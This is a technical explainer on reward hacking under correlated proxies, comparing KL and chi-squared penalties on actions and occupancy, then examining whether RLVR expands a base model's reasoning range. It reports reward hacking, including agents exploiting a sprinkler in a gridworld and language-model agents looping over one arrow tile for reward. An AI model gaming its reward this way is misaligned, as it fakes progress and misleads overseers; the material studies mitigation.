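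They then define a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. This definition excludes a score that falls wherever the true reward rises, which nobody would choose as a proxy. It allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never reaches, such as a car parked permanently on an on-ramp. In all five of their tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated under the reference policy, but the correlation broke down when they trained a policy on the proxy alone.

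Reward models can meet the definition too. If a model's mean squared error on the reference's behavior is at most ε times the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

### A lower limit on true reward

Measure each reward in standard deviations under the reference, σ_R for the true reward and σ_proxy for the proxy:

true gain = ( J(π, R) − J(ref, R) ) / σ_R

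proxy gain = ( J(π, proxy) − J(ref, proxy) ) / σ_proxy

The team's main theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π‖μ_ref) ) )

The proof subtracts r times the standardized true reward from the standardized proxy. Under the reference, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the reference to the new policy changes the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from true reward.

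For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 1, and the proxy gain is 0.9 standard deviations. The remainder accounts for at most 0.6 standard deviations of the gain, so the true gain is at least 0.3/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.6, the guaranteed true gain is only 0.17.

The theorem suggests maximizing

J(π, proxy) − λ · √χ²(μ_π‖μ_ref), with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

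A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 needs a λ of 0.87 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.99 needs only 0.14. With a stronger correlation, less of the proxy is unrelated to the true reward, so there is less to exploit. For a given proxy gain and divergence, the guarantee rises with r, and so does the ceiling that the paper's lemma puts on it. The factor 1/r seems to favor weak proxies, and the paper's text describes the guarantee as decreasing in r, but that description appears to be a mistake.

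The same inequality limits the gains from a heavy-tailed reward. The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², so a large gain at almost no chi-squared divergence is impossible if the proxy's variance is finite. (Very heavy tails, including the 1/t² tail of the earlier example, have infinite variance.)

The theorem does not always guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw's team construct tasks in which a better policy exists but the guaranteed gain is not positive for any policy. If a policy does anything the reference never does, its chi-squared divergence is infinite and the theorem guarantees no gain. Developers also can't calculate r without knowing the true reward.

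### Chi-squared in place of KL

Let d be the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a state and action. Apart from constants, both divergences are averages over the new policy's behavior:

KL: average of d + e^(−d)

chi-squared: average of e^d + e^(−d)

As d grows, the KL term grows linearly and the chi-squared term grows exponentially. At d = 10, where the ratio is about 22,000, the KL term is 10 and the chi-squared term is about 22,000. The square root in the theorem reduces this gap but doesn't remove it. Suppose a policy does something 1% of the time that the reference does once in a million times. Its KL divergence is 0.082 nats and its √χ² is 10. If the reference does it once in a trillion times, KL rises to 0.22 nats and √χ² to 10,000.

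Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach the same divergence from a different problem. (This is a different team from the developers of ARMOR.) Their developer has a fixed set of n pairs of responses from the reference, with a label for the better one in each pair, and can't collect more. How far the accuracy of a reward model trained on these pairs carries over to a new policy depends on the coverage coefficient:

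C(π) = average of π(y)/ref(y) over π's responses = 1 + χ²(π‖ref)

If the reward model's root-mean-square error is e under the reference, its average error under π is at most √C · e, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. When the coefficient C is 100, the average error under π can be as large as 10e.

Chi-squared preference optimization changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y)/ref(y) with z + ln z. The z term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty and the ln z term to a KL penalty. The KL term is needed because, under chi-squared alone, the best policy may give some responses zero probability, which breaks the derivation that DPO relies on.

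They prove that, with a suitable β, the method falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the comparison policy's coefficient. Ordinary DPO's guarantee instead depends on the worst-covered policy it could have chosen. But the constant in the new guarantee grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, and the best β depends on a coefficient that developers don't know.

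If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under this mixed penalty makes a response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does. Under KL alone, the limit is about e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000, so the mixed penalty works much like a quantilizer's cap. In the earlier question with four answers, a one-point reward for answer C raised its probability from 0.01% to 69% under a KL penalty, but raises it to only 0.09% under the mixed penalty. The mixed penalty limits C this much whether C is a lethal dose or the correct diagnosis.

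### States in place of actions

In the insulin simulator, the policy sets the doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that chooses nearly the same doses as the reference but gives slightly smaller ones more often. These small differences add up and push the patient's typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

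A simplified version of a construction in their proofs shows how this happens. Suppose a patient is healthy until the controller skips a dose, then permanently ill. The reference policy skips a dose with probability 1% at each step, and the new policy with probability 2%. With γ = 0.99, the discounted average KL divergence between their actions is only 0.0013 nats per step, but the discounted share of time the patient spends ill rises from 50% to 66%.

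They use this kind of task to prove a general result about penalties on actions based on KL, chi-squared and many related divergences. For any such penalty, however the developer scales it, there is a task in which some policy beats the reference on the penalized proxy but has lower true reward. The proof picks the task after the developer has fixed the penalty, so a well-tuned penalty on actions may still work in a particular task.

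The chain rule shows how far apart the two measures can be. Imagine stopping each run at random, with a probability of 1 − γ after every step. The occupancy measure is the distribution of the last state and action. By the chain rule, the KL divergence of the whole history up to the stop is the sum of the divergences at each step, weighted by the chance of getting that far:

Σ_t γ^t · (average KL at step t) = 1/(1 − γ) · (discounted average KL per step)

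Keeping only the last state and action throws information away, which can't increase a KL divergence. Therefore

KL(μ_π‖μ_ref) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · (discounted average KL per step)

With γ = 0.99, the occupancy divergence can be up to 100 times the average action divergence per step. For the skipped doses it is 0.058 nats, about 44 times the average. Multiplying the action penalty by 100 would allow for this, but it would also penalize every changed action 100 times as heavily, including actions that don't affect later states, for which the two divergences are equal.

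Occupancy is harder to penalize because nobody can calculate it directly in a large task. Laidlaw's team train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference's. Its output estimates the log-ratio d, and they subtract a penalty based on that estimate from the reward. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). To keep training stable, they had to cap the penalty for any one state and action, so it stops growing for the rarest states, where it matters most according to the theory. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little.

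### Results in five tasks

Besides traffic and insulin, the team tested three other tasks. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out political costs. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The third task used a chatbot with 1.4 billion parameters. Its proxy reward model had 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion supplied the true reward.

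The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
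| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The insulin experiment shows the clearest benefit from penalizing divergence in occupancy rather than in actions alone. Neither penalty on actions alone beat the reference policy, while the chi-squared penalty on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. KL on states and actions did almost as well, so switching from KL to chi-squared added little here.

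Chi-squared's advantage over KL was clearest in the tomato gridworld, where it scored 9.17 on states and actions, compared with 6.86. It even scored higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so that policy was evidently not the best possible.

KL did better in some of the other comparisons. As a penalty on states, it had the higher median in the pandemic simulator, though its results varied more between runs (a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 0.15). As a penalty on actions, it did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty on states alone barely improved on the reference and did worse than either penalty on actions. Every method fell far short of the best achievable result in the pandemic simulator.

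For the chatbot, median reward was only slightly higher with chi-squared (16.94 ± 0.07) than with KL (16.81 ± 0.27). The evidence that chi-squared is more reliable is stronger. Chi-squared beat the reference at five of the nine coefficients tested, and those five spanned a hundredfold range. KL beat it at only two, which differed by about a factor of three. When GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, compared the chatbot's answers with the reference's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons, while the KL runs won between 12% and 54%. These experiments penalized chi-squared itself, whereas the theorem uses its square root.

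Choosing the best coefficient for each method required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They also report that ORPO's policies still visited some states that the reference rarely or never reached, because the discriminator had too little training to recognize them. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits.

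They also work out the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. If g is the proxy gain, then

true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.46 standard deviations. Policies trained on this objective had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's, as expected, and were competitive on the true reward.

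A harder problem arises when good and bad policies are both far from the reference. Suppose a truly better policy gains 2 points of proxy reward at a divergence of 2, while a policy that exploits the proxy gains 5 points at a divergence of 3. The better policy scores above the reference only if the penalty is less than 1 point per unit of divergence, and above the exploiting policy only if the penalty is more than 3 points per unit, so no penalty coefficient ranks it above both.

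*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) checked for this in four gridworlds, with ten runs of each. With the square root of chi-squared and one type of policy, a suitable coefficient existed in every run of one gridworld and in no run of the other three. For a second type, the share of runs with a suitable coefficient ranged from 0% to 60%. The test compared only three fixed policies, so a penalized agent might still find another improvement, as ORPO did in its own tomato task.

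### From chatbots to agents

The chatbot column has no occupancy results because the two approaches are identical in single-turn chat. The prompt is the state, and the model has no influence over which prompts it receives. If μ₀(s) is the probability of a prompt, the ratio of the occupancy measures is

μ₀(s) · π(a|s) / ( μ₀(s) · ref(a|s) ) = π(a|s) / ref(a|s)

which is just the ratio for the response. Treating each token as a separate action changes little. The state is then the text so far, which records every earlier choice, so keeping only the last state discards nothing. The occupancy KL equals its upper limit, 1/(1 − γ) times the discounted average per token, for every policy, and a different coefficient makes up for the factor.

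Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two approaches to give different results as developers train agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Whether they do depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the agent's full transcript, the equality for KL still holds, because a tool's replies, even if random, have the same probabilities under both policies, and these cancel in the ratio.

The measures differ if the state is something outside the transcript, such as the files on a server or the balance of an account, because many different transcripts can lead to the same result. Occupancy KL for these outside states can't exceed the KL for full transcripts, so it isn't a stricter test. But it ignores harmless differences in wording, so a developer can penalize changes in what the agent causes without penalizing changes in how it writes.

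Çağatan and Zhao (2026) give an example of the behavior at issue in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to act in text versions of simple gridworlds. In one, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models instead learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. For the two largest models, the observed reward settled at about 22, while the hidden reward for real progress ended near 0, compared with a maximum of about 50.

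All of these runs included a KL penalty on actions with a coefficient of 0.01, which didn't prevent the loop. The experiment doesn't show whether a stronger penalty, or one on occupancy, would have. An occupancy penalty could detect a boat that spends its whole run on two squares if the reference policy travels more widely. But the untrained models scored near the minimum on both rewards, so staying close to them would have had little value. The hidden reward probably rose during training, and if so, the loop wouldn't count as reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition.

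Çağatan and Zhao suspect that the models never found the better route because they settled on the first rewarding one. Larger models, finer-grained feedback and prompts that encouraged exploration did not help. GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, fell into the same loop without training on the task. If that model were the reference, the loop would not count as extreme under either kind of penalty.

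## Reasoning models: whether training leaves the base model's support

Çağatan and Zhao suspected that their models missed the better route because they never tried it. A similar question arises for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model to solve problems that its base model could not, or only makes the base model's rare successes common. In most of the open models tested, RLVR mainly made existing successes more frequent, and long runs often left models able to solve fewer problems overall. There are exceptions, and the result depends heavily on how many attempts the base model gets at each problem.

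### Almost nothing lies outside the support

A language model's output layer gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p(token) = exp(score of the token) / Σ exp(score)

where the sum runs over all tokens. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability, and so does every text of finite length. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that training can therefore make a correct solution much easier to reach without changing the model's strict support at all. By the strict test, even a model that writes only gibberish has stayed within its base model's support.

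Truncated sampling is an exception. Nucleus sampling, described earlier, discards the least likely tokens at every step, so any text that needs a discarded token has probability exactly zero. Some of the experiments below use nucleus sampling, so the system they test may be unable to produce a solution even though the underlying model gives it nonzero probability.

A workable test needs a cutoff. One option is a threshold, so that an answer counts as within the base model's effective support if its probability exceeds some small number. Another is to ask whether the base model finds the answer within k samples. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

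1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer with a probability of 0.001 per sample appears at least once in 64 samples about 6% of the time, and in 3,000 samples about 95% of the time. Whether an answer is judged to be outside the base model's support therefore depends on the number of samples, k, as well as on the model. Even after 8,192 failures in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the answer's probability is below about 1 in 2,700.

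Here p is the total probability of all responses that reach the answer, because any particular long response is too unlikely to appear twice.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that makes the cutoff explicit. For a policy π and a base model ref, it is

Cov_N(π‖ref) = probability that π(y)/ref(y) ≥ N, for y drawn from π

The coverage profile gives, for each value of N, the share of the policy's outputs that are at least N times as likely under the policy as under the base model. A low share means that the base model covers the policy's outputs well.

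In the earlier four-answer question, Policy 1 has no ratio above 1.11, so its profile is zero for any larger N. Policy 2 gives answer C 1% of the time, at 100 times the reference's rate, so its profile is 1% up to N = 100 and zero beyond. Policy 3's profile is 0.1% however large N is. Its KL divergence is infinite, but the coverage profile shows that the reference covers 99.9% of its behavior.

KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio, while the coverage profile describes the log-ratio's upper tail. A low average limits the tail:

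Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1), for N above e

If a policy's KL from the base model is 2 nats, at most 16% of its outputs can be a million or more times as likely under the policy as under the base model. But KL adds up over tokens, so for long responses this limit soon exceeds 100% and is no longer useful.

Chen's team trained models on a graph reasoning task and measured how well they covered the distribution the training data came from. The final KL grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage did not depend on length. In one run, KL kept improving as coverage got worse. For large N, coverage also predicted better than KL whether a model would solve a problem within N attempts.

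The paper proves that, for tasks with right and wrong answers, best-of-N sampling with a number of samples proportional to N can match a target policy except for a shortfall of about Cov_N. The coverage profile therefore gives roughly the share of a trained model's successes that the base model could miss even with about N tries.

### When the base model gets more attempts

The best-known evidence that RLVR stays within the base model's range comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They drew n responses per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged

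1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. If one response in four is correct, two of them chosen at random include it half the time.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts at each problem.

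An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model answers each of 100 problems correctly 10% of the time, while the trained model always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 70% and the base model 10%. More attempts don't raise the trained model's score, but the base model's rises to 72% with 12 attempts and nearly 100% with 64.

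Yue's team also tracked Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training. They trained it on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on 821 other problems from that set and on a second set, MATH500.

| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
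| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The case that training narrows a model's range is stronger for longer runs. Between 150 and 450 steps, the model's score on Omni-MATH rose about three points with one attempt and fell more than four with 256. The early results don't support the paper's claim that base models consistently score higher at large k. The researchers also trained this model with five other algorithms, and all six trained models beat the base on MATH500 at k = 256, by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

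Less random output doesn't fully explain the narrowing. When Yue's team raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output had about the same entropy as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. As in the ARMOR experiments, the penalty may have done little to stop the policy from dropping correct methods, though this doesn't explain why pass@128 fell.

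Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result: a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the base model at every k tested. Distillation trains the model on text it might never have produced itself, whereas RLVR can reinforce only the model's own responses.

### How likely the trained answers were

Pass@k shows whether the base model can solve the same problems as the trained model, but it might do so by different reasoning. To check, Yue's team picked two AIME problems at random, had each model answer each one 16 times, and measured the base model's perplexity on the responses. Its perplexity on the trained model's responses matched the lower part of the range for its own, so the trained model's answers looked like the base model's more typical ones.

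Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is a weak test of novelty. It averages over all the tokens, so a new step in a long solution could easily go unnoticed.

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

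In a related test, Wu and colleagues took solutions to mathematics competition problems from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how likely the solutions were under the model before and after training. On olympiad problems that only the trained model had solved, perplexity on Claude's solutions fell from 1.65 to 1.38. On AIME 2024 problems, it rose from 1.70 to 2.12 where only the base model had succeeded, and from 8.76 to 14.91 where neither had. Training thus made some correct solutions more likely and others less likely, including solutions to problems that neither model had solved.

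### Right answers by luck

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the answer to a given problem within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time, and within 8,192 tries almost always. A model whose wrong answers vary more gets more of these lucky hits. Wu's team found that training reduced the variety of final answers in every comparison, so the base model probably gets more lucky hits at large k.

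*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-pass@k, which counts a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO and had another language model check each solution several times. They also read many solutions and found that the base model often reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) review the debate in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and report that measures like this often show larger gains from training than pass@k does.

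A checker makes mistakes too, and they matter more as k grows. If it wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions, then given 100 of them, it will accept at least one about 63% of the time.

Yue's team had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were five of six and four of six, leaving out one unclear case for the base model. These samples are small. The programming results are better evidence against the objection, because the curves followed the same pattern and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

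### Problems gained and lost

*ProRL* (2025) makes the most prominent claim that RLVR expands a model's range. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for unusually long, using a KL penalty and periodically resetting the reference. According to Tu and colleagues, *ProRL* reported solutions that sampling from the base model could not reach, with the largest gains on tasks where the base model had done badly.

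Wu and colleagues, including four of ProRL's developers, tested two versions of this model and several other models problem by problem. They usually allowed 1,024 to 16,384 attempts, but only 256 for OLMo-2.

| Trained model | Both solved | Only trained model solved | Only base model solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
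| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model in the study. If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. The excess of losses is clearly too large to be due to chance for ProRL and Skywork, but chance could explain it for Phi-4 and OLMo-2.

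ProRL's losses also look worse as counts than as rates, because its base model had solved 2,563 problems and failed 841, leaving about three times as many to lose as to gain. Version 2 lost 6.8% of the problems the base model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had failed.

Results varied by task. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96% of the problems on the first attempt and its base model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% on the first attempt, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Those three are the best evidence that training expands the base model's support, though more attempts could reverse the result.

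Wu's team also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, using the same starting model and dataset. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model matched or beat the base model on all six mathematics tests, while the DAPO-trained model did worse than the base model on four. Further training therefore does not always narrow a model's range.

### Whether longer training helps

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into two stages. Early on, the model exploits what already works, which can narrow its range. With longer training, it explores more, and its range can grow.

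Two of the experiments above show no sign of the second stage. In the table from Yue's team, pass@256 on new Omni-MATH problems falls throughout. Wu's team followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO training and found net gains on two of six tests, but these had become losses by the end. Both runs may have been too short to reach the second stage, since ProRL's case for expansion is based on much longer training.

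In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues found that the ability a model showed after short training was mostly ability it already had. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model, it solved all 29.

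On average, the base model answered these problems correctly 23.5% of the time, and it solved 91% of them within 16 attempts. Failing once when choosing the most likely tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem. The result shows that training corrected many failures on problems the base model could already solve sometimes, but it provides little evidence about problems that the base model solves once in 10,000 tries.

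In a related model, much of the early improvement was in formatting. The reward required the answer to appear inside a particular marker, and the base model often found the right answer but left the marker out. Du's team reproduced most of the gain from short training without training the base model, by strengthening a few of its internal features linked to formatting.

However, when they continued training for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even when they ignored formatting. They regard this as a modest improvement in reasoning. The increase doesn't show that the new answers lay outside the base model's effective support, because training can also raise accuracy by making rare correct answers common.

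The base model's range also depends on the prompt. With a few worked examples, Du's base model scored 74.8% on GSM8K, almost the same as the trained model's 76.0% without examples. On MATH-500, a harder set, the trained model still scored higher, 61.4% to 45.2%. Yue's team deliberately gave no worked examples, so their tests may understate what a well-prompted base model can do.

The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters. They leave open what much longer training does to much larger models.

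### Why rare answers are expensive to find

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, and each training step samples eight responses to it, as in Yue's GRPO runs. The chance that at least one is correct is 0.8%. If all eight fail, they earn the same reward, and that problem provides no learning signal at that step.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that a better method can't always avoid this problem. They measure coverage by C, the largest ratio of a response's probability under π* to its probability under the base model, where π* is the best policy under a KL penalty.

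In their setting, an algorithm can sample responses and request their rewards, but it has no information about a response until it samples it. They show that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow at least as fast as C, up to a limit set by the KL penalty. The only alternative is to request rewards for a sizable share of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text.

In the proof, only one response is good, the base model rarely produces it, and the algorithm isn't told which one it is. The algorithm can sample from the base model until that response appears, which takes about C tries, or it can search for a policy that favors it. The number of policies to try grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a response, so with enough features, searching is no faster than sampling.

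The limit comes from the earlier bound. With a KL penalty and rewards between 0 and R, any probability can rise by a factor of at most about e^(R/β). With a weaker penalty, the best policy can rely on rarer responses, which can also make that policy harder to find.

With poor coverage, training needs many samples, but not necessarily many reward labels. The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the base model and at first requests rewards only for those that differ enough from the ones it has already scored. The number of labels then doesn't depend on C, although the number of samples still does. This is most useful when people provide the labels. When a program can check the answers quickly, as in RLVR, generating the samples usually takes more compute than scoring them.

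Exploring step by step can also help. If a solution requires 20 choices in a row and the base model makes each one correctly half the time, it completes the solution about once in a million tries. If the learner could check each choice before going on, it would need only about 40 tries at single choices. Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove a similar reduction for language models, in which coverage of single tokens replaces coverage of whole responses.

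Their results apply to a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. The hidden response also belongs to a single prompt, so the algorithm has no easier problems to learn from. Real training uses thousands of problems, and practice on easier ones may raise the probability of solving a harder one before the model has ever solved it. If RLVR does expand a model's range, this is a plausible mechanism.

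Changing the reward can also help. Tu and colleagues describe work that found GRPO tends to reinforce correct answers that were already likely. Adding a bonus for unlikely correct answers and training for longer improved results in theorem proving when the model had several attempts.

### Covered but narrow

A policy is extreme in terms of coverage only if it does things the base model would hardly ever do. A policy can therefore collapse onto a few of the base model's answers and still count as fully covered. If the base model flatters users in 30% of its answers, a model that always flatters them has a probability ratio of only 3.3 for flattery. The other 70% of answers have changed completely, but four samples from the base model would usually include a flattering one.

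As with KL divergence, detecting such a collapse requires swapping the two policies. Cov_N(ref‖π) is the share of the base model's outputs that have become at least N times rarer. For Policy 1, which always answers A, this share is 10% at every N, because the reference gives other answers 10% of the time. Wu's count of problems that only the base model solved detects a similar loss only if every correct method for a problem disappears, so it does not change when a model loses four methods out of five.

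Coverage can also miss rare behavior that becomes common. If the base model recommends a lethal dose once in 1,000 answers and the trained model does so every time, the probability ratio is 1,000 and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. With a cutoff of 3,000 samples, the lethal dose is within the base model's effective support, so the trained model counts as fully covered.
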